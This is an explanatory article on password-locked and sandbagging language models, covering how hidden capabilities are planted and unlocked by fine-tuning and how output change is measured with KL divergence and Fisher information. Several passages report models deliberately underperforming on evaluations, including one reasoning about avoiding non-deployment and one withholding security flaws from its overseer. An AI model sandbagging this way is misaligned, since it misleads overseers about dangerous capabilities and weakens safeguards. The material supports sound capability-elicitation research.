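# How much output change unlocks hidden capabilities in password-locked and sandbagging language models

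## What are password-locked and sandbagging models, and what counts as unlocking them?

A password-locked model is a language model trained to do a task well when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and to imitate a weaker model when it doesn't. It is one kind of sandbagging model, which is a model that scores below its ability on an evaluation, whether because of training, an instruction or a strategy of its own. Researchers build such models as "model organisms", deliberately giving them an unwanted behaviour so that they can study it while knowing which ability is hidden. In the usual experiment, researchers hide an ability and then look for the least further training that restores it.

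The "lightest" training that unlocks a model could be the training that uses the fewest examples, changes the fewest parameters, has the model take the fewest bits of information from the data, or shifts the model's outputs the least. These measures can differ, since training on a single example might unlock a model while changing every parameter slightly. The shift in outputs is of particular interest because a tiny shift that restores an ability might suggest that the model already had the ability and that training only uncovered it.

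### Why a low score is ambiguous

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide which safeguards each model gets. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that if a low score is misread, a model able to do harm could be deployed with too few safeguards, without anyone outside knowing. A model can score low without choosing to hide its abilities. A developer could train it to hide them from an auditor, which *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. A failed attempt to remove a dangerous skill might also leave the skill intact even though the model answers poorly.

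Models can also sandbag on useful work. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that scans code for security flaws, reports those its overseer could have found anyway, and withholds the rest. To the overseer, the model appears to have ordinary skill.

The pattern of a model's answers on a multiple-choice test can sometimes reveal that it is sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows from clinical neuropsychology the principle that someone who does not know the answers scores at chance, so someone who scores well below chance must know the answers in order to avoid them. But small language models told to underperform do not score well below chance. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B instead favoured certain positions in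 the list, choosing option E in 31.8% of its responses and option F in 26.1%. A model that imitates a real weaker model may not show even this preference for certain positions. When Taylor and colleagues had one team build sandbagging models and another try to detect them, neither reading transcripts nor prompting exposed the models that imitated a weaker one.

A low score can mean that a model's ability is latent or that it is absent, and these cases differ in how much data and computing power someone needs to get the model to perform the task. Someone with little of either may be able to bring out a latent ability, but would have to teach the model an absent one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that both cases can start from exactly the same score.

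### Some basic terms

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities form its output distribution, and multiplying them along a sequence gives the probability of a whole answer. In greedy decoding, the program running the model always picks the single most probable token. (The literature also calls this sampling at temperature 0.)

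Greedy decoding makes scores sensitive to very small changes in the output distribution. If the right token has probability 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51, a tiny shift turns a wrong answer into a right one. Greenblatt and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to lock a model by training it to output uniformly random tokens. The lock was poor because, when all tokens are about equally likely, greedy decoding picks the correct one if it remains even slightly more likely than the rest.

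Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with worked answers, and adjusts the parameters to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own answers, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and training makes answers like those more likely. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources either method needs by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added matrices.

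### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

Greenblatt and colleagues give what they call an informal account of capability. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example, translating single words from French to English, the prompt can ask the model to play a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary, because a model that could not translate French could then look the words up. A capability is *hidden* from a party, such as an auditor, if some prompt brings it out but that party does not know the prompt.

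It is very hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has tried might still reveal it. Whether a capability is hidden also depends on who is looking, since the developer who chose the password can know about a capability that is hidden from an auditor.

*Unlocking* then means restoring the hidden performance on ordinary prompts without using the password. This nearly always involves more training. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that the definition in terms of prompts leaves out capabilities that no prompt reaches but that light fine-tuning could easily bring out. Donoway and colleagues instead say that fine-tuning *elicits* a capability when it surfaces structure the model already had but could not readily access, and *teaches* one when it adds predictive structure the model lacked. Eliciting can take little training. In their example, acceptable replies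 to "What is 2 + 2?" include "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A model that can already produce all of them only needs to learn which kind of reply is wanted, and one example may be enough.

Training data can also supply the skill it is meant to unlock. One worked translation can hardly teach a model French, but fifty thousand could teach it much of the vocabulary. *Password-locked models*, a Redwood Research post that described the idea before the larger experiments, warns that fine-tuning can give a model new skills, so a good score afterwards may overstate what the model could do before. Neither definition specifies how many demonstrations a model can be trained on before the result no longer counts as unlocking.

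### How to build a lock

The recipe needs two policies, which here just means two ways of answering. Call the strong one $\pi^{\text{strong}}$ and the weak one $\pi^{\text{weak}}$. For a set of task prompts $x$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, Greenblatt and colleagues assemble the training set

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\; y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

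and fine-tune a model on it. So the model sees weak answers after bare prompts and strong answers after prompts with the password at both ends. Their default password is "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which contains no hint about how to solve anything and therefore passes the test of a reasonable prompt. In 80% of the weak examples they also insert a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish. Without these decoys the model might learn to do well whenever something odd surrounds the problem.

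For their coding task, for example, they collected 3,837 programming problems that GPT-4 could solve and converted them to C++. The strong policy is Deepseek-7B-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions. The weak policy is the much smaller Pythia-1B, which they fine-tuned to imitate the strong policy because otherwise it often didn't really attempt the task. They then went back to the original Deepseek model and trained it on the locking set.

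Suppose a problem asks for a program that reads a list of numbers and prints the second largest. The locked model should write what the strong policy would write when given the password, and otherwise what Pythia-1B would write, which should be a recognisable attempt but more likely to fail. The score is the share of problems for which the model's greedy answer is correct, meaning that the program produces the reference outputs within half a second.

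To unlock the model, the experimenters fine-tune it on prompts without the password, using demonstrations such as GPT-4's solutions. Then they test it on held-out problems. They split the problems into separate sets, with 10% for training the weak policy, 40% for training the lock, 30% for unlocking and 20% for testing. They treat the model's score with the password as the ceiling. One measure of success is the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the gap between the locked score and the password score that the unlocking training closes.

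### Other ways to make a model sandbag

A password lock is stored in the model's parameters. The simplest alternative leaves the parameters unchanged and instructs the model to do badly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts a study in which the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before the user's text) told a model to answer wrongly wherever a right answer might give away dangerous information. Deleting the instruction restores performance immediately, without training, so an experimenter studying unlocking has to leave the instruction in place and train against it.

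In strategic sandbagging, the case that worries people most, a model underperforms without being told to, because it infers that a low score would serve a goal it has. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes an experiment in which a model learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It did worse than without that information, and its written reasoning stated the need to underperform. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary data-analysis questions to Kimi K2.6, which they had prompted to act as though it were concealing a goal from its developers. The model sandbagged on 43% of the questions when a note presented them as a proxy for dangerous capabilities and high scores as a warning sign, and on none of them without the note.

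Even this is partly artificial, since the disposition to conceal came from a prompt. Haroen and colleagues had first tested 13 open-weight reasoning models for signs that they would hide misaligned aims under observation, and found none that did. Experiments on strategic sandbagging therefore still rely on models that someone set up to scheme.

Locks also differ in what the model does while locked. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) compares four locks on the same three base models: an instruction to answer badly, a password lock trained with LoRA, a lock trained with reinforcement learning, and a password lock with extra training that diverts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. Its LoRA lock trains the model to answer *wrongly* without the password, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues train the model to answer like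 a weaker one. A weaker model still gets some problems right, so the two locked behaviours differ from good performance by different amounts, and a measurement of the output change that unlocks one may not apply to the other.

### How much change, between which two distributions?

Once a password-locked model has been through unlocking, there are three output distributions to keep apart. For an ordinary prompt $x$ and an answer $y$:

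- $p_{\text{locked}}(y \mid x)$ is the locked model on the ordinary prompt;
- $p_{\text{password}}(y \mid x)$ is the same locked model, with the same parameters, when the password surrounds the prompt;
- $p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)$ is the fine-tuned model on the ordinary prompt.

The size of the output change depends on which pair researchers compare. Comparing the locked model with the tuned one measures the effect of the unlocking training. When researchers measure this effect as a KL divergence (an expected log-ratio between two distributions) on a stated set of prompts, it is called the endpoint divergence. Comparing the locked model's outputs with and without the password measures how much the lock conceals. This comparison requires no training, because the same parameters produce both behaviours.

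The remaining pair, tuned against password, helps show whether the training restored the hidden behaviour or reached a similar score in a different way. For example, fine-tuning on demonstrations from a programmer with unusual layout and naming habits could restore all of the hidden coding ability, yet leave the tuned model far from both the password behaviour and the locked behaviour because of differences in style. A large endpoint divergence therefore doesn't prove that the training taught the model much.

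With the distributions fixed, the question is how little a fine-tuned model can diverge from the locked model on ordinary prompts while scoring close to the password score on those same prompts. An actual training run may well change the model more than this minimum. A small minimum is not enough to tell whether the training revealed the ability or taught it.

### Why study models with a deliberate lock?

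Outside the laboratory, the last question is nearly impossible to answer. Greenblatt and colleagues note that there are few known natural cases of a model having an ability that ordinary prompting misses. In many studies, a little fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, but they observe that it is often unclear whether the fine-tuning exposed a surviving capability or restored one that had been lost.

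With a password-locked model, researchers can use the password to confirm beforehand that the hidden capability is there. Taylor and colleagues counted a model as a sandbagger in their game only if the password raised its score by at least ten percentage points on some evaluation. The gain had to be replicable and statistically significant, and the password could not contain any help with the task. Finke and colleagues call keeping the ability under the lock retention, and they pair it with robustness, the lock's resistance to simple elicitation. Both matter when testing an elicitation method, because failure is no evidence about the method if the model has lost the ability, and success is little evidence if a few turns of prompting can break the lock.

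A model's score with the password shows only that it has at least that much ability. If the model scores higher after fine-tuning, the extra could come from further latent skill or from something newly learned, and there is no way to tell which from the password lock.

The bigger worry is that these locks may be too easy to undo. In most of Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, the same training taught the model to give strong answers after the password and weak ones without it. The good behaviour is therefore recent and "salient", in their word, and the lock may be a simple check for a phrase. A capability that a model picked up in its original training and never practised in that form could be harder to elicit. Taylor and colleagues similarly caution that, despite their encouraging results, capabilities may be harder to elicit from models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning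 than from models with a password.

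## How is a change in a model's output distribution measured?

Researchers usually measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the possible answers $y$ to one prompt, the definition is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Each answer contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by its probability under $p$. The sum of these contributions is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The information a model absorbs from its training data is also measured in bits, but it is a different quantity.

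### The order of the two distributions

Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result. Suppose a task has only two outcomes, right and wrong. The locked model ("old") answers correctly with probability 0.01, and the fine-tuned model ("new") does so with probability 0.9. Then, in nats,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})=0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.01}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.99}\approx 3.82,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})=0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.9}+0.99\ln\tfrac{0.99}{0.1}\approx 2.22.$$

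KL(new‖old) is 3.82 nats because of the correct answers, which the tuned model gives often and the locked model gave rarely. KL(old‖new) is 2.22 nats because of the wrong answers, which the locked model gave almost always and the tuned model gives rarely. If the lock were deeper, with the locked model's probability of a correct answer at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, KL(new‖old) would rise to 7.96 nats but KL(old‖new) only to 2.30. With the tuned model's probability of a correct answer at 0.9, KL(old‖new) can't exceed ln 10, about 2.30, however deep the lock is.

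*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models after their initial training, describes the same contrast in general terms. KL(new‖reference) is large when the new model puts substantial probability on answers that were unlikely under the reference model. KL(reference‖new) is large when the new model puts little probability on answers that were likely under the reference model. Many authors call these "reverse" and "forward" KL, but the labels depend on which distribution an author treats as the target, so writing out the order is safer.

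KL becomes infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to an answer that $p$ can produce. A language model's ordinary probabilities are never exactly zero, so they avoid this problem. With greedy decoding, however, each model has only one possible answer to a prompt, so KL is zero if the two models' answers match and infinite if they don't. An experimenter who scores greedy answers therefore has to measure KL on the probabilities from before the greedy choice.

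### From tokens to whole answers

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities that makes up an answer's probability into a sum. Taking the average over answers drawn from $p$ gives the chain rule for KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text of the answer before position $t$. The formula adds up the differences between the two models' next-token distributions at every position in an answer generated by $p$. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) states this as a theorem and credits it to earlier work. The marker that ends an answer counts as a token, so a difference in how soon the models stop also adds to the total.

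The divergence of a whole answer is a sum over token positions, so it tends to grow with length. If two models differ by an average of 0.03 nats per token on programs of 100 tokens, they differ by 3 nats per program. A paper could report either figure, and software varies in which one it computes. Lambert's sample code adds up the log-probabilities over the answer before subtracting, which gives a per-answer figure. The routine documented in PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* returns a contribution for each token, which the user can sum or average.

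An average per token can also hide where the change is. A single token may determine whether a 200-token program is correct, such as the one that selects ascending or descending order. If the two models differ by 3.82 nats at that token and agree everywhere else, the average is 0.019 nats. A slight change of style that produces a difference of 0.019 nats at every token gives the same average and total.

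### Estimating KL from samples

The sum in the definition can't be computed directly because it runs over infinitely many possible answers. The simplest alternative, the Monte Carlo estimate, draws answers from $p$, computes $\log p(y)-\log q(y)$ for each and averages the results. It is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence never is. In the two-outcome example, a single answer drawn from the tuned model gives an estimate of 4.50 if it is correct and −2.29 if it is wrong. The average approaches the true divergence of 3.82 only over many draws.

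Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by using the chain rule. They still draw whole answers from $p$, but at each position they compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions, over the entire vocabulary, instead of looking only at the token that happened to come up. Every term is then non-negative, and they prove that the variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate. (Statisticians call the technique Rao–Blackwellization.)

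Amini and colleagues tested their estimator on GPT-2, an early language model, comparing versions from before and after training to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts and drew 4,000 answers for each. With one answer per prompt, the simple estimate averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and theirs averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. A popular alternative, which adds the correction $q(y)/p(y)-1$ to each log-ratio, did much worse, averaging 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute this to negative reviews, which the tuned model rarely writes but the original model found quite likely, so $q/p$ is enormous when one appears. Comparing a tuned model with a locked one may well cause the same problem, because successful unlocking makes the locked model's weak answers rare.

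An estimate of KL(new‖old) also needs answers written by the new model, and an estimate of KL(old‖new) needs answers written by the old one. According to the PyTorch documentation, its routine estimates neither divergence on tokens from any other source. The demonstrations used in unlocking experiments come from such a source. Scoring GPT-4's solutions under the locked and the tuned model shows how much more probable training has made those solutions, but it does not give the KL divergence because neither model wrote them.

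### The choice of prompts

The definition above applies to one prompt. In practice, researchers average over a collection of prompts, and the result depends heavily on which prompts they include. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's answers to programming problems by 3 nats each and doesn't change its other answers. The average divergence is then 3 nats on a set of programming problems, but only 0.03 nats on a set of general requests where one in a hundred is about programming. Adding the password to the prompts could also lower the average, because the locked model already performs well with the password and fine-tuning may change little there.

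For unlocking, it is natural to measure the change on the held-out ordinary prompts that produce the score. Prompts from the newly trained task can suit other questions, including, surprisingly, how much a model forgets of old tasks when it trains on a new one. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted this forgetting very well ($R^2 = 0.96$).

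### Fisher information as the curvature of KL

KL compares two sets of outputs without using information about what happened inside the network. Fisher information connects the outputs to the parameters. If $\theta$ is all of a model's parameters and $d$ is a small change to them, Fisher information describes how $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+d})$ grows as $d$ moves away from zero.

At $d=0$ the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is zero. Its slope there must also be zero, since KL is never negative and a function that touches its minimum is flat at that point. The growth therefore starts with the second derivative, or curvature. *Natural Gradient Methods* works this out by differentiating KL twice with respect to the new parameters and then setting them equal to the old ones, as *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) shows in full. The result is the Fisher information matrix,

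$$F=-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2\log p_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)^{\top}\big],$$

where the average runs over answers that the model itself produces. Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues (2023), in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance*, prove that the two forms are equal by differentiating, twice, the fact that probabilities sum to one. For a small step it follows that

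$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+d})\approx\tfrac12\,d^{\top}F\,d.$$

$d^{\top}Fd$ is, to first order, the average squared change in the log-probability of the model's own answers. If a change to the weights doesn't change those log-probabilities, $d^{\top}Fd$ is zero, even if the weights move a long way. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) expands KL with the new distribution first and gets the same matrix, so the order of the two distributions makes no difference for small changes. For a language model, $F$ also depends on the prompts, just as KL does.

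In the two-outcome task, the only parameter is the probability $\theta$ of a correct answer, and the Fisher information is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$. This is 4 at $\theta=0.5$ and 101 at $\theta=0.01$. An increase of 0.1 percentage points is a much larger relative change when the starting probability is tiny. For a step from 0.49 to 0.51, which can be enough to flip a greedy choice, the approximation and the exact formula both give 0.0008 nats.

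### Fisher length and weight distance

A simpler measure of how far training has moved a model is the Euclidean distance between its old and new weights, but this distance depends on arbitrary choices about how the network is parameterized. Suppose an engineer replaces a weight $w$ with $1000u$ and stores $u$. The network computes the same function as before, but a step of 1 in $w$ is now a step of 0.001 in $u$. The squared step is a million times smaller, but the Fisher information with respect to $u$ is a million times larger, so $d^{\top}Fd$ stays the same.

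The same holds in general, and *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) gives a short proof. If $J$ is the matrix that converts small steps in the old coordinates into steps in the new ones, the Fisher matrix $F$ becomes $J^{-\top}FJ^{-1}$, and multiplying it by the converted step on each side cancels every $J$.

LoRA's added matrices act in pairs, as a product, so doubling every entry in one and halving every entry in the other changes the parameters but not the model's outputs. Even without this rescaling, equal parameter distances can correspond to very different changes in the output distribution. *Homeomorphic-Invariance of EM* (2020) illustrates this with two normal distributions whose means are 1 apart. The KL divergence between them is 0.5 nats when both have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.005 nats when both have a standard deviation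 of 10.

The proof of invariance applies to infinitesimal steps. For longer journeys, one can add up the Fisher lengths $\sqrt{d^{\top}Fd}$ of many tiny steps along a path, re-computing $F$ as the distribution changes. The length of the shortest path is the Fisher–Rao distance. Unlike KL it is symmetric, and going through an intermediate distribution can never make the total shorter. Miyamoto and colleagues note that for nearby distributions KL is about half the square of this distance. For the two-outcome task they derive a closed formula,

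$$d_{\mathrm{FR}}(\theta_1,\theta_2)=2\,\big|\arcsin\sqrt{\theta_1}-\arcsin\sqrt{\theta_2}\big|.$$

### Approximating the matrix for a large model

A model with seven billion parameters has a Fisher matrix with about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. A common shortcut keeps only the diagonal, which has one number per parameter. This ignores how parameters act together, so the estimated output change can be badly wrong. Suppose the outputs depend on two parameters only through their sum. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes nothing, and the full matrix correctly gives zero, but the diagonal gives a positive number. If both rise by 1, the diagonal gives half the correct value. K-FAC is an approximation that keeps some of these interactions by building large blocks of the matrix out of smaller matrices. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization*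 (2019) mentions it as a more scalable option for reinforcement learning.

Another shortcut, the "empirical Fisher", computes gradients at the answers in a dataset instead of at answers sampled from the model. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) shows that the two are equal if the data follow the model's own distribution. Demonstrations for a locked model follow a very different distribution. In the two-outcome task with $\theta=0.01$, a dataset of only correct answers gives an empirical Fisher of 10,000, while the true value is 101.

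Someone who has both the locked and the tuned model can sample answers and measure KL directly, without using Fisher information. Fisher information is more useful before or during training, for predicting how far a proposed step will move the outputs.

### KL limits in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning algorithms use such predictions to keep updates small. The model learns from answers that its previous version wrote, and these become a poor guide once the new version behaves very differently. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO, therefore maximises the estimated reward while limiting the KL divergence between the old and new versions to a "trust region". In theory, the limit should apply to the largest divergence in any situation the model might face. TRPO limits the average divergence instead, which is easier to handle and performed about as well in the paper's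 experiments.

In practice, TRPO also replaces KL with the quadratic formula that uses the Fisher matrix, as *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* explains. PPO, a later algorithm, drops the hard limit and, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses either a penalty or "clipping", which discourages the ratio between new and old probabilities from moving far from 1. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) returns to an explicit limit, for training on tasks with checkable answers. It puts the new model first in the KL, whereas TRPO's original bound puts the old model first, and it argues that the theoretical guarantee holds either way. The guarantee rests on Pinsker's inequality, which uses the KL in either order to limit how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions.

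These limits apply to each update separately, and the "old" model is the one from just before that update. Lambert describes a different use of KL, standard in training on human preferences, in which a penalty grows with the divergence from a fixed reference model, usually the model at the start of this training. Only KL measured from a fixed starting model resembles the divergence between the starting and final models in an unlocking experiment. Small KL values in a training log may just reflect many short steps, which can add up to a much larger change.

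### Where the quadratic formula fails

Return to the model whose probability of a correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.9. The exact divergences were 3.82 and 2.22 nats. To apply the quadratic formula at the starting point, take $F=101$ and a step of 0.89, which gives $\tfrac12\times101\times0.89^2\approx40.0$ nats. One could equally well describe the model by its log-odds, $\ln(\theta/(1-\theta))$. In that coordinate the Fisher information at the start is $\theta(1-\theta)=0.0099$, the step is 6.79, and the formula gives 0.23 nats. Starting from 0.0001 makes the disagreement far worse:

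| Measure (nats, except the Fisher–Rao distance) | From 0.01 to 0.9 | From 0.0001 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(new‖old) | 3.82 | 7.96 |
| KL(old‖new) | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| Quadratic formula, using the probability | 40.0 | 4,050 |
| Quadratic formula, using the log-odds | 0.23 | 0.0065 |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 2.30 | 2.48 |
| Half the squared Fisher–Rao distance | 2.64 | 3.07 |

The quadratic formula assumes that the curvature stays at its starting value. As the model's accuracy rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the Fisher information in the probability coordinate falls from 101 to 4, so the formula gives too high a value. In the log-odds coordinate, the Fisher information rises from 0.0099 to 0.25, so the formula gives too low a value. The two results already differ by a factor of two for a rise in accuracy from 0.01 to 0.02. The invariance of Fisher length doesn't make them agree, because a straight step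 of finite size in one coordinate isn't straight in the other.

The Fisher–Rao distance is the same in either coordinate because it uses the curvature at each point along the path. But half its square cannot replace KL over long distances. In the two-outcome task, the distance never exceeds $\pi$, so half its square stays below 5 nats, while KL(new‖old) keeps growing as the lock deepens.

Adding up the KL of successive updates doesn't work either. If we divide the path from 0.01 to 0.9 into 100 steps of equal Fisher length, each step has a KL of about 0.00026 nats, for a total of 0.026, roughly a hundredth of either exact divergence between the endpoints. Smaller steps would push the total closer to zero, but their Fisher lengths would still add up to 2.30.

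The quadratic formula is therefore unreliable for answers that a lock strongly suppresses. In a real network it may tend to underestimate the change, because the last layer of a language model produces scores whose differences are log-odds. An experimenter who relied on it could conclude that unlocking had hardly changed the outputs when it had changed them a great deal.

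## How few examples unlock a password-locked model?

One worked answer is often enough to unlock a model when the answer is long, like a program or a mathematical solution, but it can take a few hundred when the answer is a single letter on a multiple-choice test. Greenblatt and colleagues found this in 2024 by locking models on four tasks and counting the worked answers needed to unlock them. The counts don't include how many times the model trains on each answer or the extra data used to choose the training settings.

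### Reverse fine-tuning, an earlier version of the experiment

A year earlier, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning removes old abilities or only hides them. They worked mainly with small transformers so they could know exactly what each model could do. They built some with Tracr, a tool that writes a chosen algorithm directly into a network's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

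In one task, Jain and colleagues took a model that counts how often the letter *a* appears in a string and fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. If every string in the fine-tuning data has exactly two more *b*s than *a*s, the model can give the right answer by counting *a*s as before and adding two. They call a small addition like this a "wrapper", and they found that a model typically learns one during fine-tuning when it already has a relevant ability. Deleting a few weights or neurons often removed the wrapper. They could also still read the old answer from the model's internal activity with a linear probe.

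Jain and colleagues' "reverse fine-tuning" retrains the model on part of its original data. The lost ability returned after only a few gradient steps (single updates to the weights), and they report the same for a language model trained on simple stories. The original data could in principle have taught the ability afresh, so the argument that it had survived depends heavily on the probes and deletions. A password gives more direct evidence, since the model produces good answers with it before any unlocking. Password locks also change only how well the model does a task, whereas Jain and colleagues moved their models from one task to another.

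### The four locked tasks

Besides the coding task, Greenblatt and colleagues used MATH, a set of mathematics problems that the model solves by writing out its reasoning. In a third task, code critiques, the locked model has to explain what is wrong with a program. GPT-4 made these programs by inserting a mistake into each of its own correct programs, and it also wrote an explanation of each mistake. A critique counts as correct if a separate model rates it as close enough in meaning to GPT-4's explanation. The experimenters set the cut-off using 50 critiques they had labelled by hand.

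The fourth task, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects. The model answers with a letter, without reasoning first. Every prompt includes one solved question, so the locked model learned to answer badly even after seeing an example answered correctly.

| Task | Problems | Model with the lock | Weak model it imitates | Demonstrations | Number that recovers most of the gap |
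|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's programs | Often one |
| MATH | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions | Often one |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques | Few, but the score stays below the password score |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct letters | A few hundred |

On every task they scored greedy answers to held-out problems, as in the coding task, and averaged the results over three training runs with different random seeds.

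### One demonstration, many times over

On the tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On MATH, the locked model solves roughly 3% of problems without the password and roughly 45% with it. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, one of the paper's authors, said in a talk, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, that eight examples recover most of that difference.

With enough demonstrations, the scores on code, MATH and MMLU came close to the password score, but the score on critiques levelled off well below it. This is probably because the strong policy for critiques had extra training with rewards, which gives higher scores on this task than fine-tuning on the reference critiques. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong policy's own critiques as demonstrations, the model's critique score also came very close to the password score.

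These results hardly depend on which weak model the lock imitates, and they also hold without a literal password. In one variant, the model solved MATH problems well in English but badly when they were in Spanish with formulas in a plain-text notation. A few correct Spanish solutions unlocked it, although the locking data contained no correct solutions in that format.

Training on solved problems unlocks the model, but putting similar solved problems in the prompt did not. On MATH, the researchers tried prompts with one to ten solved examples, two well-known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions) and various distortions of the password. Only prompts containing something very close to the real password raised the score.

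Training on a single demonstration still takes more than one step, however. Greenblatt and colleagues showed the model that demonstration 256, 512 or 1,024 times. With four demonstrations, they showed it each one 64, 128 or 256 times. The total is therefore between 256 and 1,024 presentations for any number of demonstrations below 256, and between 512 and 2,048 for 512 demonstrations. A model with one demonstration gets nearly as much training as a model with hundreds, but on less varied material, and all of its weights can change throughout.

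The experimenters also chose among the three training lengths by comparing scores on the test problems, which an auditor with only one demonstration could not do. This inflates the published scores, though probably only slightly because there were just three options. Each run on the long-answer tasks took only about one hour on a single graphics processor.

### Do long answers carry more information?

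Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU takes more demonstrations because an answer letter contains less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise. Krasheninnikov likewise says in his talk that each MMLU sample gives "basically just one token of information".

By a rough calculation, a few dozen correct letters would be enough for an ideal learner that knows both the strong and the weak policy and only has to work out which one the demonstrations call for. If the strong policy gives the correct letter a probability of 0.6 and the weak one 0.35, each correct letter favours the strong policy by a factor of 0.6/0.35, or about 0.8 bits. If the lock had set the learner's odds at a million to one in favour of the weak policy, 26 correct letters would make the odds about even, and ten more would bring them to about 200 to 1 in favour of the strong policy.

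Suppose instead that the demonstration is a 200-token program, and that the strong policy makes each token only 10% more probable than the weak policy does. The factors multiply to $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. A single program would then turn million-to-one odds against the strong policy into odds of about 190 to 1 in its favor.

The explanation therefore correctly predicts that one program is worth more than one multiple-choice letter, but it makes a program worth dozens of letters and doesn't obviously account for hundreds. Fine-tuning is not an ideal learner, though. It can lower the error on a demonstration by memorising that the answer to one question is C, without improving the model's answers to other questions. Memorising a program word for word takes a larger change, and the quickest way to make a good program more probable may be to make good programs more probable in general.

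The tasks are also hard to compare because Greenblatt and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for MMLU than for the others. The same number of updates could therefore change the MMLU models much less. With fewer than 256 answer letters, these models saw at most 1,024 presentations. Above 256 letters, more demonstrations also meant more training, so some of the improvement at a few hundred letters could come from extra training rather than extra information. The MMLU experiment also used a different base model, a different weak model and a prompt with a solved example. A cleaner test would lock one model on MATH and unlock it once with full solutions and once with final answers only, at the same learning rate.

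### Demonstrations from one subject unlock others

An auditor may have good demonstrations for only part of what a model can do. To simulate this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and tested them on every domain. They divided MATH by topic (algebra, geometry, numbers) and by difficulty, and MMLU into four groups of subjects. They also locked one model on both code and MATH, then unlocked it with demonstrations from only one of the two.

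When the demonstrations didn't cover every domain, the model usually did as well as if they had. Transfer was complete on MATH and varied by subject on MMLU. Transfer from code to mathematics is the most informative case, because a C++ program is very unlikely to teach a model geometry. If training on programs restores the MATH score, the model very probably already had the mathematical ability.

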